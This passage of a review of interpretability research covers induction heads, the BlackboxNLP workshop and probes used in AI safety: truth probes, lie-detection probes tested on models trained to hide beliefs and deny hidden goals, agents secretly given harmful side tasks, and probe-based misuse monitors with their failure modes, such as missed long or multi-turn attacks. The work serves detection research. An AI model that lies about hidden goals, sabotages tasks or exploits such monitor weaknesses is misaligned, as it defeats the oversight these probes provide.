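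Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy. The researchers also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the second term's matrix should match identical tokens, and the head's output should make the copied token more likely. A summary of the matrices' eigenvalues supported both predictions for all the induction heads. The researchers considered this test imperfect because a matrix can pass it and still make some tokens less likely to be repeated.

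When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token and does nothing. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads use separators in the same way.

The weights can also explain errors. In a one-layer model, suppose a head helps to complete both *keep in mind* and *keep at bay* by attending from *in* or *at* back to *keep*, which makes *mind* and *bay* more likely. Attending to *keep* has the same effect from either word, so the head also makes *keep in bay* and *keep at mind* more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in their models. A probe or a heat map would not have revealed why they occur.

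These results come from very small models. Even for one layer, the table of a head's effects has about 2.5 billion entries, because it pairs each of some 50,000 tokens with every other. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of it to knowing how a huge database works without being able to hold its contents in mind. They reported that larger models also form many induction heads, built in the same basic way. But they had made little progress on feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

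### BlackboxNLP from 2023 to 2026

After the 2023 panel, the groups continued to meet separately. In slides for BlackboxNLP 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic interpretability researchers "rarely attend" the workshop or ACL conferences, despite invitations. There were exceptions, such as Nanda and others, who had published a study of linear representations at BlackboxNLP in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability also got its own workshop at ICML in 2024, and a regional one in New England, NEMI, which held its second meeting in Boston in August 2025.

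In 2025 BlackboxNLP organized a competition in mechanistic interpretability using *MIB*, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues had presented that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods.

In the first track, three teams looked for circuits, meaning the smallest sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. One task was to complete sentences such as *When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. To test a circuit $C$, the organizers replaced everything outside it with values from a different input. They then calculated

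$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $N$ is the whole network and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit. If $m$ is 3 for the network, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, then $f = 3/4$.

The organizers evaluated circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the network and summarized the results with two scores. One measures how far $f$ is from 1, so 0 is best. There was little room left to improve on the sentence task in GPT-2, where the best entries scored 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the best existing methods and 0.75 for random circuits. On multiple-choice questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, one entry scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of an existing method.

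The other score rewards high values of $f$. On the sentence task in GPT-2, the best entry reached 2.43 and the best existing method 2.30. A value above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole network does, so it contains useful components but does not accurately copy the network's behaviour. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the ranking depended on the score.

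The only team in the second track looked for variables, such as a city's continent. They built two non-linear versions of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a vector to swap. The table gives the average percentage of swaps that changed Llama 3.1's answer as expected.

| Variable | Alignment search | Simpler non-linear version | More flexible version |
|---|---|---|---|
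| continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| the "carry" in an addition | 54 | 53 | not tested |

The new versions clearly helped with facts about cities but not with the carry. Extra flexibility didn't improve results further in the rows where both were tested. Arad and colleagues warned that very flexible methods can find features that aren't in the model, and compared this to the memorization problem in probing. They called for more controls, as Hewitt and Liang had for probes six years earlier.

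The competition is also evidence that the communities had begun to mix. Wiegreffe worked on the benchmark, and so did Iván Arcuschin, who later co-organized the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Arad and colleagues acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, one of the main charities supporting research on AI risk, and called their own subject "mechanistic interpretability" without comment. But only four teams took part, a small turnout for one of the largest workshops in NLP.

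BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists both decoding information from representations and mechanistic interpretability among its many topics. The organizers scheduled the ninth workshop for 28 October in Budapest and added a special track for short papers that repeat established results with random baselines, effect sizes, or new models and datasets.

A related reproducibility challenge, with submissions due at the end of July, invited researchers to re-examine published papers. They could strengthen the baselines, remove parts of a method to see which matter, test it on other models or tasks, or change how it is evaluated. BlackboxNLP welcomed negative results and explained that such work often has no suitable venue. The challenge's description cites academic papers and LessWrong posts, including one arguing that sparse autoencoders make systematic errors when they reconstruct a model's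 vectors.

Meanwhile, the separate workshops grew. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted over 600 people, about as many as had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP. They planned the third, at ICML 2026, partly around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work at any stage and on all aspects of the subject. The posters shown in Seoul that July included studies using linear probes, so the workshop was applying the label "mechanistic interpretability" in its broad technical sense.

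Researchers are still working out how to compare probes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, describe linear probes as widely used and examine a measure of how similar two of them are. If $u$ and $v$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data, the similarity is

$$\frac{u^{T}\Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^{T}\Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma\, v}}$$

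An earlier study compared probes with a reference probe trained on a new kind of data, using a similarity measure that gives little weight to differences in directions where the data hardly vary. This similarity almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would do on the new data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Ying and colleagues extended the finding to more models, layers and concepts, and proved why it holds when the two classes are equally common and the probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class.

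## Probes in AI safety research, 2022 to 2026

Researchers train grammar probes on sentences that linguists have labelled. Safety researchers wanted to probe for things that are harder to label, such as whether a model believes what it writes. A language model can write falsehoods because it imitates people's mistakes, or because its training rewarded answers that only looked right. If its representations still encode the correct answer, a probe might recover it. From 2022, researchers built probes for truth, then for lies. By 2026, Google was running probes in Gemini to detect people misusing it.

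### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without correct answers, which people can't always supply. CCS turns each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The researchers take the model's vector for the end of each text, then subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Both groups then have the same average, so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier can no longer tell which word a text ended with.

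A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right term penalizes a probe that avoids inconsistency by always answering 0.5. The table shows the loss for some invented answers to *Are cats mammals?*

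| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row has the lowest loss even though its answer is wrong. The formula rewards consistent answers whether or not they are correct, so a trained probe may have true and false reversed. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways and reported the higher accuracy.

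CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, including RoBERTa. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the desired result for a probe meant to detect a model's knowledge independently of its output, but the prompt did not mislead most of the models.

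### What else CCS can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss fits any yes-or-no feature of the questions equally well. Let $h$ be 1 if a question contains the letter *z* and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

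No probe for truth can do better. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find that probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised probing method, on prompts about film reviews with either *Banana* or *Shed* added at random. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and from many random starting points it learned to separate *Banana* from *Shed* perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though it may only have detected whether the proposed answer matched the word in her statement. Supervised probes still worked well, so the information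 about the review was still present.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency can't be enough to identify truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's hidden assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference must be knowledge. In support of this, taking the main direction of variation between the paired vectors works about 97 to 98% as well as CCS, without using a consistency loss.

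### Transfer and interventions

Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that one early set of supervised truth probes failed on statements containing *not*. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) therefore built datasets of simple statements with different topics and structures, such as *The city of Paris is in France*, its negation, number comparisons and translations of Spanish words. They trained linear probes on some datasets and tested them on others, using LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

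In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, using both *larger* and *smaller*, were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. A probe that had memorized which words go with which label could not do this, so the test addresses the same problem as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

True statements are often more probable text, so a probe trained to detect truth could be detecting probability instead. Marks and Tegmark controlled for this by training other probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of texts that were not factual statements. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. The truth probes must therefore detect more than how probable a text is.

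Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction that a probe finds. They gave a model a few statements labelled *TRUE* or *FALSE*, followed by a new one, and shifted its vectors near the end of the new statement along the probe's direction. Let $D$ be the average probability of *TRUE* minus that of *FALSE*, and $D'$ its value for false statements after the shift. The effect is

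$$\frac{D'_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements, and the shift raises it from −0.4 to 0.3 for false ones, the effect is 0.7. An effect of 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. The table gives the effects on statements about Spanish words, for probes trained on other data. "Difference of averages" is the direction that mean projection would remove.

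| Training data and method | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

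The probes had similar accuracy on these statements but very different effects on the smaller model, so accuracy was again a poor guide to what the model uses. However, the direction for likely text in the last row also changed many answers, perhaps because probability and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. Intervening on negated statements, where the correlation is reversed, would be a stricter test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that with such simple statements, they couldn't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

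*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reason why a model might learn such a direction. Shauli Ravfogel, who developed INLP, and colleagues including Tal Linzen trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones, so knowing whether earlier statements were true helped to predict later text. The network first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

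### Probes for lies

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so a lie detector needs evidence about the model's beliefs. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research avoided much of this problem by telling a model to lie. They trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts in which the same factual text follows an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They scored each answer by averaging the probe's output over all its tokens. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated this probe at the UK's AI Security Institute.

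Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

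This training design has another weakness. If the instruction to lie is part of the input, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. Boxo and colleagues raised this kind of problem in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2025), warning that linear probes might exploit clues leaked by the text. BlackboxNLP listed the paper for its 2026 reproducibility challenge.

Cooney and colleagues trained the behaviour into the model instead of instructing it in the prompt. For example, they trained models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate *I went to the bakery* into French, such a model writes the feminine *allée*, which suggests that it holds the belief. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 across 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours. Balanced accuracy is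 the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, trained on models' answers to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The Apollo probe had an AUROC (the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer) of 0.75. It could therefore still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, and part of the failure came from a badly placed threshold. The probe also did poorly when the researchers used a prompt to produce the behaviour about gender, so the failure was partly due to its narrow training data and not only to how the models learned to lie.

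In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues obtained much better results at the research organization FAR.AI (*Telling FIBS*). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, balanced by label and controlled for length and number of messages. In most of the transcripts, the text itself shows whether the final answer is false. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that takes vectors from six layers and many tokens as input.

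Researchers tested probes on AI agents that had been secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that read only the agent's actions. Unlike those models, the probes had indirect access to the secret instruction through the agent's vectors. But steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless, so a probe that only detected the instruction would have raised many false alarms.

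Their best control for surface cues used two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, with the reasoning left out. The probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995, which the text of the denials can't explain. It might still be responding to how familiar the goal is to a model rather than to the lie, although nothing in the probe's training would obviously favour that. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes were also highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed.

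### Monitoring conversations

A company that wants to catch dangerous requests can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. A probe is much cheaper because the monitored model has already computed the vectors. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their main design, an attention probe, scores each token's vector $x_j$ and learns which tokens matter:

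$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j\, v \cdot x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot x_k)}$$

Here $v$ and $q$ are the probe's learned vectors. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on artificial conversations, using vectors from layer 31 of an 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested it on six other datasets, including medical conversations and records of AI systems using tools. Its average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models, and it used about a millionth of the compute.

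The researchers also tried to control for surface cues by removing training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as *trivial*, but some cues remained. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted *emergency*. The labels came from GPT-4o, so the probe may also have learned what GPT-4o labels high-stakes, much as earlier probes could learn a parser's mistakes.

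A probe with an AUROC above 0.91 can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 100 in 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and also flag about 1,000 low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore proposed using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model.

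Google DeepMind has used probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying research, on requests for help with cyberattacks, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, where hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code could surround the harmful request. The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error also covers other tests, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

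| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

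The plain linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging the token scores dilutes the signal. If harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones −1, a prompt with 20 of each averages 2, but a million-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but in a long harmless prompt, some token is much more likely to score high by accident. The version with 10-token windows was the best compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests.

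To control for surface cues, the study used harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The chosen probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, it missed 26% of attacks that develop over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash. When the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores were sent to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

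Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that Anthropic's 2026 misuse classifier also uses a linear probe. Their own probe, built at Reflection AI, is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that takes the vectors of the company's Beam model as input. They trained it on over a million labelled passages so that it could distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that followed it. Earlier probes were often trained with only one label for a whole conversation.

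The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations in a validation set. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional processor slowed text generation by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The labels again came from language models, and the 5% limit on false alarms is much looser than the 1% in McKenzie and colleagues' test.

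### Detection without evidence of use

These monitoring studies evaluate probes by how well they detect something in new data, not by whether the model uses what they find. This is reasonable for a detector. Amnesic probing suggested that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries to predict words, but a probe could still find them. Similarly, a company that wants to stop cyberattacks can use a probe to detect harmful requests even if Gemini's answers don't depend on the direction in its vectors that the probe uses.

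A probe used as a monitor also needs a different baseline. An untrained network helps show what a language model has learned, but a company choosing a monitor needs to know whether the probe beats other monitors it can afford. Comparing the probe with a language model that reads the same text is more useful for this. Selectivity also matters less, because a probe that learns part of the task itself is still a good detector if it works on new data.

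Transfer to new data matters more for safety probes than it did for grammar probes. A detector that relies on a correlated feature works only as long as the correlation holds, and the probe that reacted to *emergency* shows how it can break. Evidence that the model uses the probed information would help predict such failures, but testing the detector on the kind of data it will be applied to is more direct.

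Evidence of use matters again when researchers make claims about the model itself. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe for general misbehaviour could fulfil the weak hope, but the strong hope requires a probe that responds to the belief and not to something that usually accompanies it. Cooney and colleagues considered the strong hope well out of reach in June 2026. The FAR.AI results are a reason for more optimism about detection, but high accuracy on a few artificially trained models does not justify a confident claim about what a new model believes.

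### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Someone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which express a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set, would find those features without labels. A feature that is active whenever a text is deceptive can serve as a ready-made detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined their use for probing on many classification tasks. McKenzie and colleagues used ordinary probes, citing doubts about the reliability of sparse autoencoders in monitoring.

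Sparse autoencoders are also supposed to explain the model, so random baselines are a more serious test for them than for a misuse detector. Two conference papers reported such tests in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tested them on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce vectors fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

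The paper then tested sparse autoencoders on a real model's vectors and compared them with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The table gives the scores.

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

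The interpretability score result is similar to Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT were as easy to label as neurons. The editing result is more surprising, because interventions are supposed to be stronger evidence than labels. Random features can apparently pass the editing test too, so interventions need random baselines as much as probes do.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of autoencoders for trained models. Probes had similarly found sentiment in a random BERT in the "dead salmon" paper. The paper on autoencoders recommends routine random baselines and more specific measures of how abstract a feature is, since a feature that only responds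 to particular words can exist in an untrained network.
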